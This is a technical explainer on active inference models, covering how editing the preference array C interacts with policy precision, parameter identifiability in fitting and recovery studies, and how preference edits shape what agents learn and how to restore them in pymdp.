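The step size ψ is 2, which halves each correction to keep the updates stable. The script repeats the cycle 16 times, using the new γ each time. In the associated theory of brain function, γ corresponds to dopamine activity, and the script plots it as a simulated dopamine response.

#### What an edit does to γ

Editing C changes G but not F. If F is the same for every policy, it cancels in the softmax, so π equals π₀ and the error is zero for any G. If β starts at its prior value, it then stays there, and γ does not change, however large the edit. An edit can therefore affect γ only when observations favour some policies over others.

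An example with two policies shows the interaction. Let β₀ be 1, habits be flat and F be (0, 1), so the observations fit the first policy better by 1 nat. Before the edit, −G is (1, 0) and the agent favours the first policy. The edit makes the first policy's outcomes unattractive, which changes −G to (−1, 0).

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of policy 1 without the evidence | 0.731 | 0.269 |
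| Probability of policy 1 with the evidence | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| Error | 0.150 | −0.231 |
| β after one update | 0.925 | 1.116 |
| γ after one update | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| γ after 16 updates | 1.16 | 0.81 |

The evidence is the same in both columns, but before the edit it suggests that the agent is on the course it favours, so precision rises, while after the edit it suggests that the agent is on a course it would rather avoid, so precision falls. An edit in SPM can therefore affect behaviour immediately by changing the score, and later by changing how confidently the agent uses it.

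The second effect is usually small compared with the difference between a γ of 1 and a γ of 16. In the example supplied with the script, the observations rule out three of the five policies, but not the best-scoring one, and γ rises from 1 to about 1.24. Very strong preferences can make the effect even smaller. If −G were (4, 0) in the two-policy case, the first update would raise γ only to 1.02, because the agent was already 98% sure of the first policy and the evidence could change the probabilities only slightly.

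Scaling C and scaling γ remain equivalent under these updates if the information terms are turned off. Doubling C then doubles both G and the error. Halving β₀ instead leaves the error unchanged but halves the β it corrects. The ratio of G to β, which determines the policy probabilities, is therefore the same in both agents after every update.

Other designs tie precision to something else. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate β for each partner and updates it based on how surprising that partner's responses are. This calculation happens outside the agent's POMDP, which keeps the model compact but prevents the agent from forming expectations about its own future confidence. Because the update depends on surprise rather than G, editing C should affect β only indirectly, by changing which partners the agent chooses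 and therefore which responses it sees.

### Telling preferences and precision apart from behaviour

Unlike the programmer who made the edit, a researcher who sees only the resulting choices has to infer which number changed, and several explanations may fit them.

Suppose an agent's rate of playing at even odds rises from 0.62 to 0.90, starting from a win preference of 3 and a precision (γ) of 1. Raising γ to 4.4 would explain this, and so would raising the win preference to 6.4. The agent's choices after a reading of "bad" show which one changed. With the higher precision, the agent plays with probability 0.29, because playing still has a slightly negative value and the agent now acts on that more consistently. With the stronger preference, it plays with probability 0.62, because its preference for winning now outweighs the poor odds.

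Multiplying all of C by a constant *k* is harder to separate from a change in γ, because it doesn't change which outcomes the agent would gamble for. Choices after a reading depend only on the product γ*k*. Choices before the reading also depend on the information term, which is multiplied by γ but not by *k*, so a researcher needs both kinds of choice to estimate γ and *k* separately.

Even then, the estimate of the product is much more accurate than the estimate of γ. For an agent with preferences (0, 3, −1), *k* = 1 and γ = 1, the usual formula for sampling error gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the product and 0.51 for γ, based on 100 choices at even odds and 100 after a reading of "good". Reducing the error on γ to 0.1 would take roughly 2,600 choices of each kind. At γ = 16, the agent would almost never deviate from its best action, so neither number could be estimated well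 from 100 choices of each kind.

#### The fitting routines in SPM

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) gives a worked example of fitting both kinds of parameter. Simulated subjects search a T-maze for a reward over 128 trials, with log-preferences of 4 for a reward, −4 for a missing reward and 0 for other outcomes. In this paper, α and β are the parameters of the gamma distribution over precision, so α is not the action precision. Both start at 2, which gives an expected γ of 1.

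SPM's `spm_dcm_mdp` routine jointly estimates preference strength and β from one subject's choices. It searches for the values that best explain the choices while staying close to a prior, which here has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/16. The search converged at the 13th iteration, and the prior pulled the estimates towards its mean, as intended.

To test whether the method could detect a group difference, Schwartenbeck and Friston simulated two groups of eight subjects whose β differed by a quarter. The fitted values differed clearly between the groups (t = 6.627, p < 0.001), and a hierarchical model accurately recovered the size of the difference. When they repeated the simulation with no difference, the model comparison gave a probability of about 0.7 that there was no group effect.

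This is good evidence that the routine can detect a change in β, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish that change from an edit to C, because the simulated groups differed only in β. Schwartenbeck and Friston argue that the two parameters control distinct aspects of behaviour and can be estimated fairly efficiently. They also warn that parameters may have similar effects, and recommend checking the posterior covariance, which shows whether a lower estimate of one parameter could compensate for a higher estimate of the other.

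The later routine by Smith and colleagues can fit α and β as well as loss aversion and the win preference, in any combination that the user lists. With the same prior variance of ¼ on each logarithm, one standard deviation around the starting value covers about 9.7 to 26.4 for α and 0.61 to 1.65 for β. The routine returns the posterior covariance as `DCM.Cp`, which a user can convert to correlations:

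```matlab
Cp = full(DCM.Cp);
sd = sqrt(diag(Cp));
R  = Cp ./ (sd*sd');      % values near 1 or -1 signal a trade-off
```

The check matters most for α and β. In a one-step task with flat habits, choices depend only on the ratio α/β, so the separate estimates of α and β depend on the prior. Suppose the true values are α = 16 and β = 0.5, and the data determine the ratio of 32 exactly. Because both logarithms have the same prior variance, the routine would move them equally far from their starting values and report α = 22.6 and β = 0.71. Both estimates would be wrong, but the model would predict every choice as well as it would with the true values. Tasks with longer policies, uneven habits or updates to β can provide the information needed to estimate α and β separately.

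Researchers can also remove the redundancy before fitting. *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder* describes a model fitted to patients' choices in which the policy probabilities are a softmax of −G, with no γ, so the fitted α accounts for all the randomness. A similar choice arises in *Active inference and the two-step task*, whose model gives information gain its own weight. About half of the subjects had a weight large enough to distinguish them from pure reward seekers. One of the scale of C, the information weight and γ would have to be fixed before fitting the other two, because choices depend only on the products of γ with each of the other parameters.

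#### Recovery studies

A parameter recovery study simulates agents with known settings, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the true values. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* does this for α alone. It simulates two groups of five agents for 300 time steps each, with an average α of 8 in one group and 24 in the other. The estimates separated the groups, and the paper describes recovery as fairly good. However, the prior on α has an upper limit of 20, below nearly all the values expected in the second group, so the fit could show that their α was high but not how high. The test also doesn't show whether a change in γ or C would have been mistaken for a change in α.

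*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for γ. The simulated agents chose between two arms and a hint in either a volatile or a stable context. They had a γ of 2 and a strong habit of asking for hints in the volatile context, and a γ of 4 and a weak habit in the stable one. For a representative run, the fit gave a γ of 5 for both contexts in all five rounds of cross-validation. The fit preserved the contrast in habits but doubled their strength.

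Poschl concludes that behaviour in this task adapts mainly through habits. But γ differed by a factor of two between the agents that produced the data, so the procedure also failed to recover a real difference in precision. The search tried only 1, 2.5 and 5 as values of γ. Strong preferences may also have contributed to the failure to recover the difference. In the simpler models of the same study, the preference is 5 for a win and −5 for a loss. With preferences of that size, an agent that knew which arm won 70% of the time and which won 30% would favour the better one by 4 nats. At γ = 2, its odds of choosing that arm would already be about 3,000 to 1, so doubling γ would change very few choices.

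The same study includes agents whose γ falls as they become less certain which arm is better. A model with a constant γ scored better on their choices than the model that had generated them (10.1 against 17.4, where lower is better). Real changes in precision can therefore affect choices too little to justify an extra parameter.

*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) found a related problem in telling whole models apart. It combines active inference with a model of reaction times and simulates 23 datasets per model. The fitting procedure often selected a simpler version when the fullest one had generated the data, and it recovered the other active inference versions only modestly well.

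Results outside active inference suggest that preference strength is generally hard to estimate. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, reward sensitivity was the parameter recovered least well, with a correlation of about 0.46 between original and recovered values. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* reports a correlation of −0.79 between value-guided and random exploration in a two-armed bandit, which suggests redundancy between the influence of value on choice and the randomness of choice.

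Some parameters of active inference models can be recovered well under a suitable design. *When Feedback Matters* varied two likelihood parameters independently over 81 combinations and simulated 90 trials in each of two conditions. The recovered values correlated with the true ones at about 0.96. None of the recovery studies above varies γ and the scale of C together. A similar grid over these two, with choices both before and after the agent has resolved its uncertainty, would directly test whether an edit to C can be mistaken for a change in precision. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares reweighted preferences with likelihood precision, which is a different parameter from γ, and states that it does not test formal identifiability.

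## Whether an edit stays confined to goals once the agent acts and learns

Likelihood precision is how reliably observations indicate hidden states, and depends on how sharp the A array is. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* compares changing this precision with changing C, in agents that learn part of A as they go. Rewriting C changed what those agents learned. This supports a third view, that only the goals change at the moment of the edit, but the agent then goes to different places and learns from what it finds there.

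### How a preference reaches the learned likelihood

The counts from which an agent learns A, one for each pair of observation and hidden state, are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a list of probabilities. After each observation *o*, the agent updates the counts for that observation:

a(o, s) ← a(o, s) + η q(s)

Here q(s) is the agent's belief about the state after updating on the observation, and η is the learning rate, usually 1. The counts for all other observations don't change. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives the new A.

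C does not appear in this rule, and the legacy pymdp functions for learning A, B and D do not take C as an input.

Preferences still affect the rule's inputs, because C changes the policy scores and, through them, which action the agent takes. The action changes the agent's next state, which determines both the next observation and the belief that the agent multiplies by η.

Suppose the agent at the gambling machine has to learn how often a play wins. It starts with counts of 4 wins and 1 loss for the good context and 1 win and 4 losses for the bad one, which give the earlier win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The bonus for learning parameters is off. With the preference for a win set to 1, an agent that always takes its most probable action reads the hint first. With it set to 3, the agent plays right away. Suppose also that the hint would be "good" and a play would win.

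| After one step | Win = 1, reads the hint | Win = 3, plays and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the context is good | 1 | 0.8 |
| Counts for playing in the good context (win, loss) | 4, 1 | 4.8, 1 |
| Counts for playing in the bad context (win, loss) | 1, 4 | 1.2, 4 |
| Estimated chance of winning, good context | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Estimated chance of winning, bad context | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The edited agent has split the count for one win between the two contexts in proportion to its belief in each. The other agent has added to its counts for the hint but learned nothing about playing. The difference grows over many trials. With the preference for a win set to 1, the agent never plays when the hint is "bad", so its counts for playing in the bad context never change, and it cannot correct its estimate of 0.2 if that is wrong.

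In pymdp, C affects the learned A only through the agent's behaviour. If two agents with different C arrays are given the same actions and observations, they learn the same A. As a control, a user can record one agent's run and pass it to `infer_parameters` for both agents, which shows how much of a difference in A comes from the paths they took.

Learning B works similarly. The agent adds counts only for the action it took, from the state it believes it left to the state it believes it reached. Its predictions about an action it never tries in a given state stay at their starting values. In SPM, preferences also influence B more directly, because policy probabilities weight its counts.

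An edit to C can take time to affect what the agent learns. In pymdp's notebook on learning in a grid world, the agents use `learning_mode="offline"`, which postpones all learning to the end of a 50-step block. With this setting and the pragmatic term on, an edit halfway through a block would change the agent's path at once, but A and B would not change until the block ended. The notebook turns the pragmatic term off, so C cannot affect learning there.

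### Three lethal needs on a small grid

The agents in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* forage on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile, and must maintain their levels of food, water and oxygen. Food and water fall by one level per step from a maximum of 10. Drinking restores a third of the water range, but the water tile submerges the agent, whose oxygen then falls by two levels per step from a maximum of 6. Oxygen recovers by one level per step on land. The agent dies when any of the three runs out, so an agent that drinks for too long can suffocate.

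The agent knows the map, how its movements work and how its body changes. It sees its own position exactly, and a cue identifies what is on the current tile with 95% accuracy. It must infer its three bodily levels from noisy readings and learn how those readings relate to the true levels, which is the only part of A it learns. It plans three steps ahead and values information about hidden states, but gets no bonus for improving A. Preferences can therefore affect learning only through where the agent goes.

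The experiment varies two things independently, which gives four conditions. One is likelihood precision. The agent has a fixed budget of reliability for its three readings. In the even allocation, each reading is correct with probability 0.65. In the selective one, the need that the agent believes is closest to its lethal limit gets 0.9 and the other two get 0.525. The other is C, which either stays fixed or changes at every step according to the agent's beliefs about its body:

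preference for food = 15 − expected food level

preference for water = 15 − expected water level

The preferences for food and water therefore lie between 5 and 15, and an empty tile normally has −1. When the expected water level drops below 1, the preference for water stays the same, but food and empty tiles get −500. When the expected food level drops below 1, water and empty tiles get −500 instead. Oxygen has no such rule because it has no tile.

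This amounts to a runtime edit at every step, and some of the edits are very large. When water is critically low, standing on the water tile scores more than 460 nats better than standing anywhere else, even allowing for errors in the cue. The three needs have 11, 11 and 7 possible levels, so one observation can provide at most ln 847, or 6.7 nats, of information about them. Curiosity therefore has no influence on a choice between reaching the water and not reaching it when water is this low.

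### Why likelihood precision affects beliefs directly

Changing the reliability of a reading differs in kind from editing preferences, because the agent uses A to interpret every observation. The effect is easiest to see for a need with six levels and six possible readings, when the agent starts with no information about the true level.

| Probability that the reading is correct | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
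|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the reported level after one reading | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Odds of the reported level against any one other | 5.5 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| Information gain from the reading, in nats | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1.31 |

An edit to C would not change any number in this table. A change in likelihood precision alters what the agent believes after the next reading, what it expects to observe under each policy and how much information it expects to gain. It also affects learning directly, because the rule for updating the counts uses q(s), and a sharper belief puts most of each new count on one level instead of spreading it over several.

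The same group's earlier paper, *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, tested how much of the benefit comes through planning. One version of the agent used the selective precision to update its beliefs but planned as if all readings were equally reliable. With a weak prior on A, its survival was 20 percentage points lower than the full agent's. With a strong prior, survival fell from 0.905 to 0.023. (The supplement gives a policy precision of 1 for these runs, but the main text gives 16.) Likelihood precision therefore affects planning as well as perception, just as C affects more than goals.

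Precision doesn't fully explain what those agents learned, either. After the same number of observations, the selective-precision agent's model of hunger readings had an accuracy of 0.629, compared with 0.299 for the even-precision agent's. But a control agent that sharpened its *least* urgent need reached 0.524, although its hunger readings were less reliable on average than the even-precision agent's. The paper named a comparison with changing preferences as the next step, and *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* makes that comparison.

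### Survival on the original and additional layouts

The researchers ran each condition on 11 arrangements of the food and water tiles, with eight random seeds and 20 episodes of up to 120 steps.

| Likelihood precision | Preferences | Share of the episode survived | Steps, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Fixed | 0.56 | 67 |
| Even | Rewritten | 0.67 | 80 |
| Selective | Fixed | 0.83 | 100 |
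| Selective | Rewritten | 0.94 | 113 |

The 95% interval for the effect of selective precision is 0.12 to 0.44, and for both changes together it is 0.18 to 0.56. For rewritten preferences alone it is −0.06 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with a small harm as well as a sizeable benefit. The comparison also favours precision, because the agent can sharpen its oxygen readings, whereas the rule for C can protect oxygen only by drawing the agent away from the water.

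The average for preferences combined two opposite results. Rewriting C raised survival by 0.36 on the five layouts where the baseline agent did worst, but lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. One possible explanation is that rewriting C commits the agent too strongly to a single need, which helps an agent that is failing and hurts one that is coping. Errors in the agent's beliefs about its body were not the cause, since survival was the same on every layout when the rule for C used the true levels. The drop in survival on the easier layouts did not depend on the exact size of the penalty, and it remained when the researchers removed the threshold.

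However, they had noticed the split only after seeing the results, so they tested it on 72 more layouts, chosen without looking at how the interventions performed. They ranked these layouts by difficulty using only the baseline agent and fixed the analysis in advance. The predicted benefit did not appear on the 24 hardest layouts, where rewriting C had an effect of −0.008 (interval −0.025 to 0.016). The effect was 0.059 on the middle third and 0.190 on the easiest, the reverse of the original pattern.

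The planning horizon may explain this, though the paper doesn't test it. On 51 of the 72 layouts, the baseline agent typically survived ten steps (0.083 of the episode) in the ranking runs, about as long as a full supply of food or water lasts. The hardest layouts were the ones among these 51 where the agent had to travel furthest. An agent that plans three steps ahead cannot foresee reaching a tile four or more moves away, so all its policies lead to tiles it values about equally. No edit to its preferences for food and water can then steer it toward either.

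Across all 72 layouts, rewriting C raised survival by an average of 0.080 (interval 0.046 to 0.118), and selective precision also raised it (interval 0.076 to 0.147). Combining the two raised survival by more than the sum of their separate effects, with an interval of 0.049 to 0.182 for the extra gain. The original layouts showed no extra gain, since the separate gains of 0.11 and 0.27 add up to the combined gain of 0.38. The larger, better-planned test is the stronger evidence, but it covers only one task.

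### What the foraging agents learned about their bodies

The researchers measured learning by the probability that each agent's learned A assigns to the correct reading for each bodily level. They compared the baseline with rewritten preferences in a separate run of 30 episodes of 150 steps each.

Averaged over all levels, agents with rewritten preferences had a worse model, by 0.021 to 0.040, but on the levels they had visited their model was slightly better, by 0.008 (interval 0.002 to 0.015). The share of levels they visited was lower by 0.068 to 0.123. Their model was worse overall because they had kept themselves in a narrower range of conditions and so had fewer levels to learn about.

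If an agent starts with equal counts for all six readings, its model of a level it never visits gives the correct reading a probability of 1/6, or 0.17. For a level it knows well, that probability approaches the true reliability of 0.65. Leaving a tenth of the levels unvisited therefore lowers the average by about 0.05, which is enough to account for the whole drop.

On the original layouts, the same narrowing kept the agents safer. Rewriting C kept the most endangered need 5% of its range further from its lethal limit, and adding selective precision raised this to 11%. An agent that rarely comes close to starving will know little about the bodily observations it would receive in that state. This does no harm while its preferences keep it well fed, but it could matter if a later edit led the agent close to starvation.

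On the additional layouts, rewriting C made agents less certain about their current bodily levels, as well as narrowing the range they visited. Selective precision made agents more certain and widened the range, but left the most endangered need slightly closer to its limit. So once the agents were moving around, both interventions affected more than the part of the model they changed. On the original layouts, any effect of preferences on certainty was too small to distinguish from zero, and even selective precision reduced uncertainty by only about 0.001 nats.

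### Intermediate goals and the transitions an agent never tries

Preferences can narrow what an agent learns about B as well. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents could see which tile they were on but had to learn where each move would take them. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves. Six of the 256 possible plans reached the goal.

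The experiment compared four kinds of preference. A hard preference puts nearly all its probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it over nearby tiles. Either can specify only the final goal or a different tile for each step, tracing a path. For each of the four combinations, ten agents trained for 200 episodes.

| Preference | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten in every episode from the eighth onwards |
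| Soft, with intermediate goals | Learned more slowly, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, final goal only | At least 60% in most episodes, after a sharp drop around episode 50 |
| Hard, final goal only | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

Agents with only a final goal spent 15% of their time on the goal tile with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. They could reach the tile only at the last of the five steps, so the maximum was 20%. These figures correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes.

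The agents with intermediate goals did better because they settled on a single path, but this also meant they learned less about the grid. Nine tiles and four moves make 36 combinations, and repeating one path uses only four, so these agents' estimates for many of the others stayed far from the truth. Agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes and learned much more of B. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents would cope better if something blocked one route, but they didn't test this.

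The difference in exploration comes partly from the risk term. An agent's predictions are vague for plans it has rarely tried, and a vague prediction can be closer to a hard preference than a confident prediction of the wrong tile. Suppose a preference gives its target tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01, and the agent has no idea where an untried plan would take it. The total risk over four steps is then as follows.

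| Plan | Final goal only | A goal for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Known path to the goal | 13.90 | 0.33 |
| Untried plan | 7.62 | 7.62 |

With only a final goal, the known path scores badly because its first three steps lead with certainty to tiles that the agent doesn't prefer. The untried plan scores better by more than 6 nats, so the agent tends to try it and learns from the result. With a goal for each step, the known path matches the preferences almost perfectly, so the agent has no incentive to leave it. Torresan and colleagues use this to explain why agents with only a final goal sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. These agents still usually reached the goal, because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all plans that had that action at that step.

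This experiment compares agents with different preferences, but each agent kept the same preferences for its whole run, so it doesn't test an edit. Testing one would require changing the preferences of a trained agent and then tracking both its success and its B array. A less important difference is that the agents' preferences were over states, whereas C in SPM and pymdp is over observations. This matters little here because each tile produced its own observation.

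The results suggest that if a user moved the goal to another corner after 200 episodes, an agent that had followed one path would have poor estimates for most of the moves it now needed. An agent that had explored all six routes should adapt faster. How well an edit works may therefore depend on the agent's earlier preferences.

### Weaker preferences and the likelihood

In an earlier simulation, preferences affected how much an agent learned about the A matrix. In *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022) placed agents in a series of rooms, each with 16 locations, one of which held a reward. The agents had to learn to recognise 16 rooms from their colour and the reward's location, and could make only four moves per visit.

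Neacsu and colleagues gave most agents a log-preference of 3 for a reward, but in one comparison they gave a single agent a log-preference of 0.5. After 100 room visits, this agent had collected less reward than one with the usual preference, but its counts for recognising rooms had moved further from their starting values.

This is weaker evidence than the foraging study because it rests on one agent per setting. The measure also shows how much the counts changed, not whether they became more accurate, and agents in this study sometimes confused one room with another. The cause may also differ, because these agents received a bonus for learning about A, and a weaker preference for rewards gave that bonus more influence over their choices. The foraging agents' preferences changed what they learned without such a bonus.

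### Restoring an old C

Unless the user has set up the agent to learn its preferences, C holds exactly what the programmer last put there, so writing back the old values fully restores the old goals. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent's basic preferences, such as those for safe levels of oxygen and glucose, as fixed parts of the model that experience cannot update, while the rest of the model adapts around them. The counts behind A and B, however, still include everything the agent observed while the edit was in place.

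After a user edits C and then restores it, the agent may behave differently from one that nobody edited, even though both have the same C. Suppose the agent at the gambling machine knows that the context is bad and believes that a play wins 20% of the time, based on counts of 1 win and 4 losses. Someone has changed the machine so that a play now wins 60% of the time in this context, but the agent doesn't know this. With the preference for a win set to 1, the agent never plays, so it never finds out. A user raises the preference to 5, the agent plays 45 times and wins 27, and the user then restores the old value.

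| | Never edited | Edited, then restored |
|---|---|---|
| Log-preferences (nothing, win, loss) | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| Counts for playing (win, loss) | 1, 4 | 28, 22 |
| Estimated chance of winning | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lead of playing over staying away, in nats | −0.60 | 0.12 |
| Probability of playing (γ = 16) | <0.0001 | 0.87 |

The restored agent keeps playing. Here the lasting effect is an improvement, because the agent's estimate is closer to the truth. But if the machine went back to paying 20% of the time, the agent would not simply return to its old belief. After about ten more plays its estimate would fall to 0.5, and playing would no longer look worthwhile. An agent that always takes its most probable action would then stop, and its estimate would stay near 0.5 because it would collect no more evidence about the machine.

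Users of pymdp can choose how much to undo. Since an edit produces a new agent, keeping the old one takes a single line:

```python
before = agent                                  # old goals, old counts
agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C,), agent, (new_C,))

# ... the edited agent acts and learns ...

restored = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C,), agent, (before.C,))
```

Here `restored` has the old goals and everything the agent has learned since, while `before` has the old goals and none of it. To discard only what the agent learned about A, the user has to put back the counts as well as the probabilities, because the next learning step calculates A from the counts:

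```python
restored = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.A, x.pA), restored,
                       (before.A, before.pA))
```

The same applies to B and `pB`. If the agent plans towards target states, learning B also updates the reachability matrices in I, according to pymdp's migration guide, so these need restoring too. The counts also record the edit's indirect effects. Subtracting `before.pA` from the later `pA` shows which states the agent gathered evidence about while the edit was active. The same subtraction for an unedited agent, run for the same time in the same environment, gives a baseline.

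To try out new preferences without lasting effects, a user can stop the agent from learning during the trial, either by creating it with `learn_A` and `learn_B` set to false or by leaving `infer_parameters` out of a hand-written loop. Neacsu and colleagues similarly froze their agents' counts during test blocks to measure performance without further learning. A frozen agent will still update its beliefs about the current state, and its actions may still change the environment. Restoring the old C will not reverse either of these effects.

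Some learning procedures could make an edit's effects harder to undo. In the same study, half of the agents underwent Bayesian model reduction after training. This step compares simpler versions of the learned A and switches to one if the evidence favours it. Agents with little training settled on different versions from those with more. If an edit had kept an agent out of certain rooms before this step, the simplified model could reflect its lack of experience there. The user would need a copy of the earlier counts to recover what the reduction removed.
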